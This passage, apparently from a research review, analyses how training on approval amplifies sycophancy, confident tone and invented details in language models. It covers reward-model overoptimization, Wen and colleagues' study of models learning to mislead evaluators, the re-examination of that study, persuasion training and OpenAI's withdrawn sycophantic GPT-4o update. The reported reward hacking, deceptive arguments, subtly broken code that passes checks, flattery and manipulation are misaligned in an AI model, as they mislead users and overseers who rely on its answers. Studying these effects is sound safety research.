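The reward for correctness can also outweigh the reward for the cue, most reliably when an answer cannot earn both. An answer that endorses a user's false belief is wrong by definition. If agreement adds 0.2 to the reward and correctness adds 1.39 (an 80% preference), a correction scores 1.19 higher than an endorsement, and training makes endorsements rarer. A confident tone is different because confident answers can be correct. Suppose, with the same two rewards, that 30% of the confident answers are correct and 60% of the plain ones. Confident answers then score 0.22 lower on average, and at $\beta = 1$ their share falls from 20% to 17%. At $\beta = 10$ it rises to 48%, because nearly all the answers are now correct, and among correct answers the confident ones score higher. The tone spreads without much harm, but only because this reward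 model scores correct answers higher than wrong ones.

The weak-pressure test fails here because the effect of strong pressure depends on the highest-reward answers, not the average reward. Shapira and colleagues give an example in which the prediction fails the other way. Every answer with the cue has a reward of 1, while answers without it nearly always have 0 and occasionally a much higher reward. If 1% of the answers without the cue have a reward of 3, the average gap is 0.97 in favour of the cue. Starting from 20%, the share of answers with the cue rises to 36% at $\beta = 1$, then falls to 27% at $\beta = 2$ and 6% at $\beta = 3$, as the rare high-reward answers become more common. A developer who measures only the average reward gap can therefore predict the wrong direction of change for a heavily trained model.

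### Best-of-N selection

A developer can also use a reward model without any further training. In best-of-N selection, the base policy writes $N$ answers to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest reward. An answer wins if the other $N-1$ all score lower. Let $U(y)$ be the share of base answers that score no higher than $y$. The chance of drawing $N-1$ of those is $U(y)^{N-1}$, and since the winner could be any of the $N$ draws,

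$$\pi_N(y \mid x) = \pi_0(y \mid x)\cdot N\, U(y)^{N-1}$$

With $N = 16$, selection multiplies the probability of an answer at the 99th percentile of reward by about 14 and that of a median answer by about 0.0005. The cue again spreads if answers that carry it have a higher average $U^{N-1}$ than answers without it.

In the extreme case, every answer with the cue outranks every answer without it, so the selected answer lacks the cue only if all $N$ draws lack it. With a base share of 20%, the chance of that at $N = 16$ is $0.8^{16}$, or about 3%, so the share among selected answers is 97%. Selection depends only on the ranking, so even a tiny reward gap has this effect when nothing else separates the answers. A tiny gap has a much smaller effect when reward also varies for unrelated reasons. If that variation follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the gap is 0.2, the best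 of 16 answers has the cue only about 26% of the time.

### Reward gaps in public reward models

Shapira and colleagues then checked how often real reward models favour agreement. They used prompts from SycophancyEval, a test set by Sharma and colleagues that adds a user's opinion to factual quiz questions. In some prompts the user suggests a wrong answer ("I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure"). In others the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, Shapira's team generated 128 answers, half under a hidden instruction to support the user and half under one to put factual accuracy first. Three open reward models trained on human comparisons, with roughly 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, scored the answers.

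The agreeing answers had a higher average reward than the corrections on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. The two hidden instructions may have changed the style of the answers as well as their content. The researchers did not control for length or warmth, so some of the measured gap may reflect a preference for an encouraging manner.

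The second experiment tested the direction of drift. The researchers split the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-N selection on answers from a different model, a version of Llama 3 that had received only supervised fine-tuning. As $N$ grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic where the gap favoured agreement and less sycophantic where it favoured correction. A version of the same model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic overall. These results support the predicted direction of the shift, but the experiment did not test its predicted size. The formula also assumes a reward model fitted to unlimited data and a policy that reaches the exact optimum. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that real training, which falls short of both, could alter the effect.

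They also conjecture, without testing it, that feedback from users who judge answers to their own questions produces more sycophantic models than feedback from independent raters.

### A penalty on agreement

Their proposed correction is to subtract a fixed amount $\lambda$ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. They looked for the policy closest to the ordinary trained one among all policies that are no more sycophantic than the base model. It has a single solution, and the penalty that produces it is

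$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the 55% example, $\lambda$ equals the reward gap of 0.2 at every $\beta$, and the share stays at 20%. When the reward varies in more complicated ways, the right penalty changes with $\beta$. The correction does not apply to prompts where training would already reduce sycophancy, and it never pushes the rate of sycophancy below the base model's.

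Shapira and colleagues analysed this correction only in theory. They suggest a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief, because a separate penalty for each prompt would be impractical. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection by subtracting an agreement score from the reward. Both methods need a detector that recognises agreement, including implied agreement, and a policy in training may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The developer must also know which prompts contain a false belief, and anyone who can identify them reliably is already close to being able to check whether answers are correct.

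Penalizing a cue is riskier when the cue partly reflects useful content. Wang and colleagues penalized length, using pilot runs to set a penalty that kept answers about as long as the base policy's. Two AI judges preferred these answers to the base policy's 60% of the time, compared with 67% for answers from a model trained without the penalty. Keeping answers that short apparently removed useful content along with the padding.

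### When higher reward stops meaning better answers

Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) had earlier measured what happens when the reward model is wrong in ways no one has identified. Human labels were too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the raters. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on 90% of them. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

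They described the gold score $R$ as a function of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

The constant $a$ determines the early gains and $b$ the later losses. For best-of-n selection, the gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$, so halving $b$ doubles the distance a policy can move before the gold score starts to fall. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$.

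They attribute the shortfall partly to noise. If half the variation in a reward model's scores is unrelated to quality, and the noise is well behaved, only half of any gain in reward reflects better quality. Such noise would never make quality fall, though, and they attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model will keep rewarding length after it stops helping. In their setting, a penalty on KL divergence worked like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, although they warn that this result may depend on training details.

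These curves measure the gap between predicted and actual approval, because the gold model stands in for the raters. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their setup is that it leaves out the gap between approval and quality. If the raters themselves prefer a confident tone, the gold score rises as that tone becomes more common in the model's answers, and the curve shows an improvement.

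*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the curves to methods that have no separate reward model, fitting the reinforcement-learning formula with GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, and correcting for length did not prevent the decline in quality. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulates repeated rounds of feedback and training. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, but the improvement levelled off after three rounds.

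Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the attainable gain depends on the amount of preference data, which Gao and colleagues had not been able to describe cleanly. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the largest possible gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

Beyond a budget of about $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, a policy has learned what it can from the data, and further optimization risks exploiting the reward model's errors. Because this limit grows logarithmically, 500 times as much data, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, roughly doubles the useful budget and raises the attainable gain by about 40%. The experiments fit this pattern well, even when noise reversed a third of the labels. They tested best-of-N selection and the exponential reweighting formula on stored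 answers, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. Tests with human preferences and actual policy training are left to future work. More data would not remove a bias that most raters share.

### Tests of the reward gap during training

Wang and colleagues did train policies, which tests the reward-gap condition more directly. They used starting policies and reward models of 1 to 2 billion parameters from the Qwen and Llama families, and averaged two larger reward models to measure true quality. Between 41% and 66% of the final gain in reward was not matched by a gain in measured quality. Quality levelled off but hardly fell, which they attribute to the KL penalty.

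The policies were asked about 300 studies, laws, novels and other things that do not exist, to test what they had learned. The honest answer was that the policy could not verify them. The Qwen reward model scored invented details higher than honest uncertainty, by 0.46 and 0.73 standard deviations on the answers of the two starting policies. The Llama reward model did not score invented details higher on the Qwen policy's answers, and after training it gave higher scores to answers that avoided the question.

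| Starting policy | Invented details before training | After training on the Qwen reward model | After training on the Llama reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 83% | 97% | 17% |
| Llama | 95% | 100% | 30% |

The drop under the Llama reward model happened because those policies mostly stopped answering and instead explained how to look the answer up, not because they became more honest. They left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%. The same starting policy thus learned opposite habits from two reward models that were trained on the same comparisons and were about equally accurate.

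Answers that followed a user's wrong suggestion had about the same reward as answers that did not, even though their true quality was much lower. With almost no reward gap, sycophancy hardly changed, and the rate at which policies adopted wrong suggestions stayed within 9 points of its starting level. Wang and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy would grow if the reward favoured agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports such a case with automated rubrics that treat supportiveness as deference.

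They also looked at three series of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Tulu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3), whose developers had published a version from each stage of training. The share of answers with structured formatting rose by 15 to 24 percentage points during preference training and stayed flat in the final stage, in which a program checked the answers.

The reward gap does not explain every increase in sycophancy. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) trained models on comparisons between answers from pairs of "teacher" models, using methods that learn directly from paired choices. Even though the data were neutral, the ratio of the two teachers' sycophancy rates strongly predicted the trained model's rate. A developer could therefore remove every sycophantic answer from the comparisons and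 still pass on sycophancy through the choice of teachers.

Measured drift can also mislead. Many tests of sycophancy count how often a model changes its answer after a user objects. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that this rate depends on both how far the objection moves the model and how firmly the model held its answer beforehand, and that training after the first stage changes firmness far more. The formula above accounts for firmness through $p(1-p)$. Two models trained on the same reward, with the same gap, can therefore drift by different amounts because one was less sure of its answers.

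## Whether training on approval has taught models to fool evaluators

The amplification formula predicts that training will make a cue more common if the reward favours it. Whether people then accept more wrong answers also depends on what they can check, so it can only be measured in an experiment with people. The experiment needs questions with known answers, evaluators who do not know those answers, and the same model before and after training. Wen and colleagues ran such an experiment on two tasks. Other researchers often cite it as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but a later re-examination found that part of the training differed greatly from ordinary RLHF.

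### Two tasks with known answers

The reading task used questions from QuALITY about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Wen and colleagues kept two options for each question, the correct one and the most popular wrong one. Panels of three to five people with no time limit had decided which was correct. The model had to choose an option and argue for it. For the programming task, the model wrote Python programs for algorithmic problems from the APPS benchmark.

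They used 7-billion-parameter models, a Llama 2 model for reading and a DeepSeek model for programming. They first trained each model to imitate sample solutions, which produced the base policy, and then trained it with reinforcement learning. For reading, they ran the reinforcement learning twice, with different reward models. The task-specific one was trained to imitate people's verdicts on answers and arguments from a study of AI debate by Khan and colleagues. The general one was trained on about 39,000 comparisons by Chatbot Arena voters. For programming, the reward was the two-test rule from the first section.

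The evaluators were better prepared than most raters. For reading, the researchers hired 45 native English speakers on the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. After a trial of ten items each, they kept 35, dropping people with low accuracy, especially those who agreed with whatever the model argued. For programming, they kept 10 of 20 students with Python experience. Reading evaluators could see the passage during their three minutes, and programming evaluators could run their own tests. No evaluator judged the same question twice or knew whether an answer came from before or after training.

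Evaluators also earned more for correct verdicts. On reading answers, a correct verdict earned $3 and a wrong one $1.50. On programs, a correct verdict given with full confidence earned $9 and a wrong one $1. Developers who collect ordinary preference data can seldom pay this way, because they have no answer key.

### More approval for wrong answers

Evaluators rated their confidence that an output was correct in steps of 25 points, and anything above 50% counted as approval. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved, only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The table covers 250 questions per task.

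| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

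Combining the approval and error columns shows which answers gained the extra approval. Each newly approved wrong answer adds one approval and one error, while each newly approved correct answer adds one approval and removes one error. If correctness stayed the same, the rise in approved wrong answers is half the sum of the two changes, and the rise in approved correct answers is half their difference. In programming, approved wrong programs rose by about 14 points and approved correct ones did not change, so nearly all the new approval went to programs that did not work. With the general reward model, approved wrong answers rose by about 8 points and approved correct ones by about 1. With the task-specific reward model, approved wrong answers rose by about 11 points and approved correct ones fell by about 5. These figures are approximate because correctness changed slightly.

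The error rate rose for 71% and 76% of evaluators in the two reading settings and for nine of the ten in programming, so a few gullible people do not explain the result. The programming sample was small, though, and its result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). Reduced effort does not explain the higher error rates either, because evaluators used the full three minutes on reading answers from both versions of the model. On the trained model's programs, they spent slightly longer (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

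Wen and colleagues also trained the same models on true correctness instead of a stand-in for approval, and had evaluators judge 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, so the training algorithm could improve it when the reward measured it. Approval rose only slightly or fell, and false positives increased far less than they had with the stand-in. On the reading task, the model's explanations were often unconvincing because the reward did not depend on them, and evaluators tended to answer that they were unsure.

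### How the wrong answers got through

The invented statistics about open-access publishing in the first section are one example of what changed. Before training, a model sometimes began by defending option A and ended by defending option B, and evaluators caught the switch. After training, it defended one option throughout. It also chose quotations from the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer, which could mislead even an evaluator who went back to check the text.

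Training changed the programs more subtly. A wrong program from the base policy typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while wrong programs from the trained policy could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests. In one case, the trained policy's program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests and the base policy's passed 58.3%, but evaluators rejected the base policy's program. It was divided into clearly named parts, so they could see the mistake. The trained policy's program had nested loops and conditions that were hard to follow, so they relied on their own tests, which it passed.

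Evaluators also tended to look first for common mistakes, such as code that reads past the end of a list. The trained policy made fewer of these, and evaluators had come to treat their absence as a sign that the code was correct.

Other researchers had built a detector that reads a model's internal activations, and it identified the flawed programs of a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly. When Wen and colleagues tried a similar detector on their own trained model, it did no better than chance. They conclude that a method that catches planted deception may miss deception that training produces by accident.

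### The passages the model never saw

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, reran the reading experiment to build on it. They reproduced the rise in reward without a rise in accuracy, but their trained models gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time. The base policy that Wen's team had released already chose B in 88.5% of cases.

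Chandna and colleagues traced the cause to the code, which cut each passage to 482 tokens before the model saw it. That is about a tenth of the average passage length, although Llama 2 can take in 4,096 tokens. They had GPT-4o compare the cut and full versions, and it judged that the cut version lacked the information needed to answer 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. GPT-4o's judgment can be wrong, but it answered more than nine in ten of the questions correctly from the full passages.

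The reward models had even less information. During reinforcement learning, they received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the passage. The task-specific reward model had not been trained on the passages either. The policy therefore usually had to guess, and the reward model could not tell whether a guess was right. Right and wrong answers would have earned about the same reward on average, so the policy could increase its reward mainly by making its arguments more convincing.

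To test this, Chandna and colleagues repaired the setting that used the general reward model. They switched to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and gave the whole passage to both the policy and the reward model. They also had the policy reason before it answered, and rewrote the reward model's instructions, including how to treat quotations that did not match the passage. Reward and accuracy then rose together, with accuracy going from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%, the level expected from guessing between two options.

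They then put both faults back while keeping the newer model and the new prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the passage explains most of the improvement. But accuracy no longer fell as reward rose, so there was no reward hacking by their definition. This doesn't fit their summary, which attributes the original reward hacking entirely to the missing passages, because the passages were missing here too. The newer model or the new prompts removed the fall, and the researchers did not test which. The original fall was only about two points. Their definition also would not count it as reward hacking if a policy became more persuasive while its accuracy stayed flat.

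The re-examination also repaired only one of the three settings, because each run took eight high-end processors about three days and the team had a small academic budget. It did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how often evaluators would accept wrong answers from the repaired model. The researchers found a milder version of the same fault in the programming task, where the software cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions. A limit on answer length may also have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read. The researchers did not rerun that experiment, but said they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of its result.

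### The reply, and what is left of the finding

The original researchers replied that they had designed the flaws in the rewards but not the deception. They said they withheld the passage from the reward model because a real person with limited time can't check every answer a model gives against a long article. They added that popular training software often truncates texts, and that companies with less computing power than the largest laboratories may still have to accept truncation.

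Wen and colleagues reasonably note that much public feedback comes from anonymous users who may spend a minute on a comparison. But their own evaluators had the passage and three minutes with it, so the reward model had less information than the people it stood in for. The judges in the study by Khan and colleagues also lacked the full passage, but they had help that this reward model did not, such as a tool that confirmed whether quotations were genuine. Busy raters do not explain why the policy lost most of the passage, since an assistant asked about a document normally has it. The original paper described its method as a standard pipeline and mentioned neither omission.

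The human measurements still stand: evaluators with time, training and a financial incentive accepted many more wrong answers after the model was trained on approval. The reading results show the effect of this training when the model mostly cannot find the right answer and the reward would not reflect it if the model did. They no longer show the effect on a model that could have found the right answer.

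With that restriction, the results are consistent. Evaluators are fooled most where neither they nor the reward can check the substance. False positives rose by about 24 points on the reading task, where the reward could not check the answer at all, and by 18 points in programming, where the reward checked it partially. They rose far less when the reward was true correctness. In the repaired reading setting, where the reward model could consult the passage, the policy learned to answer correctly. The tasks differ in other ways, so the ranking of the two middle cases means little, but the contrast between the extremes is large.

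This gives a developer something easy to check before running any human study. For each kind of prompt, the developer can count how often the software cuts the input to the policy and to the reward model, and ask whether the rater could have verified the answer in the time allowed. Suppose a company trains an assistant on questions about 30,000-token contracts, using a reward model that reads only the first 4,000 tokens. Training on a question about a clause on the last page will teach the assistant very little about contract law, though it may still teach it to sound like a lawyer. Longer inputs would fix that case, but not one in which the reward model can read the whole contract but has learned from raters who could not follow it.

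The audience for Dr. Fox was in much the same position as the reward model, although listeners could question the speaker after the lecture, which neither the reward model nor Wen's evaluators could do. The more important difference is that researchers coached the actor, whereas no one coached Wen's model to invent statistics. The Fox lecture shows that an audience without the means to check can approve of empty content, but it can't show that a speaker will drift toward empty content because the audience approves. Wen's experiment was meant to show that drift, and it does so only for a model that had mostly been denied the facts.

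### Training a model to persuade

A much larger experiment shows how accuracy changes when models are rewarded for changing people's minds. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political positions in Britain. Adults rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. A control group had no such conversation. The three studies collected 76,977 responses.

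One form of post-training closely resembles the best-of-N selection in the previous section. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far each reply would shift the other person's opinion. At every turn, the persuading model wrote 12 or 20 candidate replies, and the system sent the one with the highest prediction. On two open Llama models, this raised the average shift in opinion by 2.3 points, from a baseline of 7.3. The smaller of the two went from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the far larger GPT-4o of August 2024. Their largest estimate for any post-training method is a 51% increase in persuasiveness.

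Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points. The researchers suggest that these models write more uniform replies, so selecting among the replies makes less difference.

The researchers had a model with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 factual claims from the conversations. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers, who rated a sample. About 81% of all claims were accurate. Selection for persuasion lowered the share of accurate claims from the Llama models by only 2.2 percentage points, but instructions caused a larger drop. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the accurate share fell from 78% to 62%.

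Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the density of claims accounts for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between their experimental conditions. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the instruction to use evidence was more effective than any other strategy, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. A participant can't look up 25 facts during a nine-minute chat, so participants may have responded to the presence of evidence more than to its quality, like the rater who accepted an answer because of its statistics.

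This experiment differs from training on approval because persuasion was the intended target. The reward model predicted a change of opinion on a contested question, and people can change their minds for good reasons. The researchers also do not claim that false statements persuade better. Telling one Llama model to use fabricated information raised its share of inaccurate claims by 2.5 percentage points but did not make it more persuasive. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims did not add to persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute, which took part in the study, suggests that inaccurate claims may appear because a model that makes more and more claims runs out of reliable facts and starts to use weaker ones.

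Imitation had the opposite effect on accuracy. When the researchers fine-tuned the same Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, the models became no more persuasive, but their share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 points. So training on persuasive material does not inevitably reduce accuracy, and the loss came with the methods that increased persuasion.

A comparison of two versions of GPT-4o comes closer to ordinary training. The March 2025 version shifted opinions by 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. The two versions are about the same size, and the researchers attribute the difference to OpenAI's post-training. OpenAI has not published what changed, so we can't tell whether training on human approval caused the difference. The drop in accuracy was much larger than the one caused by the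 experiment's own persuasion training.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They write that this has happened in commercial products, through feedback from users rather than from hired annotators. The clearest publicly documented case is a later version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw on 28 April.

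In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the model had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May, it said that the model had gone beyond flattery and had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The second account describes the training. The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of the model's memory of past conversations, and an additional reward signal built from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

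A small change in the mixture of rewards can reverse which answers training favors. In an invented example, the primary signal scores an agreeable answer 0.3 lower than a frank one, while the thumbs signal scores it 0.5 higher. With the primary signal alone, training makes agreement rarer. If the thumbs signal makes up 30% of the total reward, the agreeable answer still scores 0.06 lower overall. At 40%, it scores 0.02 higher, and training starts to favor agreement. A team that tested each signal separately would not have seen the reversal, because only the weights changed.

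OpenAI's checks before release included automated evaluations, hands-on testing by experts and small user trials, but no evaluation for sycophancy. The automated evaluations looked good, and users in the trials seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though most of their concern was about its tone and style. OpenAI decided to release the model based on the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

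The user trials were poorly suited to catching the problem because they measured much the same thing as the new reward. A model that has learned to please people who press a thumbs-up button will also do well in a trial that asks whether people are pleased. The warning came from testers who judged the behaviour by a different standard, and OpenAI had no measurement to compare with their impression. It has since said that it will treat behaviour problems as grounds to block a release even when the metrics look good, and will add sycophancy to its evaluations.

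These accounts support part of the older research, since users rewarded agreement in answers to their own prompts, a condition that Bharadwaj's test with strangers' opinions could not reproduce. But neither account includes an experiment that isolates the thumbs data from the other changes, so the size of its contribution is unknown. The deception also differed from the kind in Wen's study. A wrong program can go unnoticed indefinitely if it passes every test an evaluator writes, but the flattery was visible in the text, and users were publicly comparing examples within days. Someone told that their plan is brilliant may believe it, but that is harder after reading that the same model praised other users' plans too.

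## How human performers and trained models adapt to their judges

OpenAI's update changed how GPT-4o treated every user at once. Many assume that people whose work is rated change much more slowly. If so, they would be a poor guide to trained models even where both respond to the same cues. The best evidence for this assumption comes from a university that collected ratings of the same teachers for 13 years.

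### Thirteen years of student ratings

Marsh and Hocevar (1991), in *Students' Evaluations of Teaching Effectiveness*, followed 195 teachers in 31 departments of a large private American university from 1976 to 1988. Students rated each teacher in at least ten different years, for a total of 6,024 classes. The university would not consider a recommendation for tenure or promotion without student evaluations.

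The questionnaire produced eleven scores, nine for aspects of teaching such as enthusiasm, organisation and workload, and two overall. The scores barely changed over the years, though they should have risen if the teachers had been learning what students reward. Once the researchers allowed for who was teaching, the year explained at most a quarter of one percent of the variation in any score. The score for workload and difficulty hardly changed, so there is no sign that teachers made their courses easier in order to please students.

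Who was teaching mattered much more. A teacher's average accounted for 46% to 68% of the variation, depending on the score, though these shares are somewhat too high because each class counts towards its own teacher's average. The share was highest for enthusiasm, the score closest to the charm that Ware and Williams varied in their lectures. The cue best known for swaying an audience was therefore one of the parts of a teacher's manner that changed least from class to class.

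Marsh and Hocevar conclude that teaching, as students perceive it, is stable. But the ratings could also have stayed flat because teachers had a motive to game them and no easy way to do it. A dull lecturer can't become charming as easily as a language model can take on a confident tone.

Students' standards may also have risen. If students judge a teacher against their other teachers, the average rating will stay the same even when everyone becomes more engaging. Marsh and Hocevar checked for a change in standards using ratings of 9,641 classes taught by other teachers in the same departments, and those ratings were about as flat. But the other teachers had the same motive to improve, so both groups' ratings would also have stayed flat if all the teachers had become more engaging and students had come to expect more.

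A third possibility is that the study left out the teachers the ratings affected most. Assistant professors who did not get tenure had to leave within seven years, so none of them could appear in the sample. Replacing teachers can change the teaching a university's students get, even if no individual teacher changes how they teach. This probably had little effect here, since overall ratings did not rise across all 15,665 classes either, including those taught by teachers outside the sample.

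Ratings declined slightly for the teachers who began the period as assistant professors, all of whom must have won tenure. The correlation between overall rating and year was −0.12 for this group, compared with +0.02 for those who began as full professors. The decline could have occurred because people tried hardest before the tenure decision, or because the university kept some people after a lucky run of early ratings. But the trend accounts for little more than 1% of the variation in the group's ratings, so neither explanation matters much.

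When Marsh and Hocevar analysed each teacher separately, about 16% had a trend that differed significantly from the average, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Some teachers' ratings rose over the years and others' fell. We can't tell from the data whether the teachers whose ratings rose had found a cue that students like or had become better teachers.

The study is good evidence that ratings did not pull a whole faculty in one direction, but weaker evidence that people cannot adapt to a judge, because this judge gave them few easy ways to adapt.

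### Schools judged by test scores

When a state rewards or punishes schools based on their pupils' test results, teachers can raise scores by teaching the subject, but it is easier to drill the kinds of question the test uses or to change pupils' answers.

*Test score inflation* occurs when scores rise faster on a high-stakes exam than on a test with no consequences attached. *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* compares state exams with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a low-stakes national test, and reports considerable inflation in several states with quite different exams. RAND's *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* compares gains on the Texas state test between 1994 and 1998 with gains on NAEP, and checks the state scores against three other tests in 20 elementary schools. It raises serious questions about whether the gains were valid.

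*Source of Lake Wobegon*, an article by a critic of this research, disputes that high stakes cause inflated test scores. It calls the evidence "less than abundant" and objects that part of it comes from an unidentified school district using unidentified tests. It also criticizes researchers who rule out deliberate cheating by educators as an explanation. The dispute matters less here than it seems to, since coaching and cheating are both ways of adapting to the test.

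Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, estimated how many teachers or administrators cheated on a multiple-choice test in Chicago's public schools. They had every answer pupils gave from 1993 to 2000 and looked for two signs in each class. The first was a jump in scores one year followed by a very small rise, or a fall, the next. The second was improbable patterns in the answer sheets, such as many pupils giving identical answers to a block of consecutive questions. Honest classes rarely show both signs, so the excess of classes with both gives the estimate. Pupils in one suspect class made 1.7 school years' progress in a single year and then lost ground.

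Jacob and Levitt estimated that cheating occurred in 3.4% to 5.6% of classes each year, depending on where they set the thresholds. With the school system's cooperation, they retested some classes under conditions that ruled out cheating. Scores fell sharply in the suspect classes, while the others kept their gains. The true share is probably higher, because the method misses mild cases. When they altered real answer sheets to imitate a teacher who corrects three consecutive answers for a quarter of the class, the method flagged only 4% of the altered classes. The estimate also leaves out teachers who filled in blank answers at random at the end of the test, a practice that seemed quite common.

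Teachers' cheating responded to incentives. After new leadership gave the tests more weight in 1996, particularly for low-achieving pupils, cheating rose sharply in low-achieving classes but not in the others. It was less common in classes where more pupils' scores did not count, and in classes that combined two grades, where a cheating teacher had to deal with two different exams.

People can therefore adapt within a few years when they have an easy way to raise their scores and a reason to use it. The university teachers had the reason but, as far as the evidence shows, no easy way. The question for a trained model is how easily it can raise its score.

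### Attempts, costs and motives

A teacher in Marsh and Hocevar's sample received about 31 class ratings in 13 years. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), a typical training run used 160 conversations per round in each environment (a type of situation, such as a user asking for help with a booking). Even in this small academic experiment, one round in one environment supplied about five times as many scores as a teacher got in 13 years. In the overoptimization work discussed earlier, Gao and colleagues chose the best of up to 60,000 answers to the same prompt.

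An attempt also takes far more time and carries more risk for a lecturer than for a model. A lecturer who tries a new style has to keep it up for weeks in front of real students, and a bad result goes into the promotion file. A model's bad answer uses a little computing time, and the low score only makes that answer less likely. Human ratings would make each attempt more expensive, but using a reward model avoids most of that expense.

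People make up for having few attempts by thinking ahead. Chicago teachers could work out that correcting the answer sheets would raise scores without trying thousands of random changes. The training method that Williams and colleagues used could find a better-scoring answer only if the model happened to produce it. Their starting model, Llama 3 8B, had been safety-trained and almost always behaved well, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. Slight differences between acceptable answers were apparently enough for training to build on.

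Successful tricks also spread differently in trained models than among human performers. After each round, Williams and colleagues took the highest-scoring sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the lowest-scoring sixteenth as bad ones, and trained the next version of the model on both. Every later conversation was with the new version. A lecturer's successful trick stays with that lecturer unless colleagues notice it and can copy it. Teachers may have copied each other in Chicago, where cheating in one class was more likely when there was cheating in other classes at the same school, but an administrator who altered several classes' answers would produce the same pattern.

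Finally, people care about things besides the rating. Jacob and Levitt's method is weak at detecting moderate cheating, so a careful teacher was unlikely to be caught from the answer patterns. Even so, their highest estimate is that cheating occurred in fewer than 6% of classes. Some of the remaining teachers cheated undetected, and others may have feared getting caught, but professional honesty presumably kept many from cheating. The nearest equivalent in a model is the habits it had before training on feedback, and in Williams's experiments the training overrode these within a few rounds.

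These differences of degree all suggest that when a finding about people carries over to models, the effect can grow much larger than it is in people. Three other differences concern what a model can learn.

### Different behaviour for the users who reward it

A lecturer gives one lecture to the whole room, so a trick that pleases a few gullible listeners and annoys everyone else lowers the average rating. A language model answers one user at a time, and it may know something about that user from the current conversation or from stored notes on earlier conversations.

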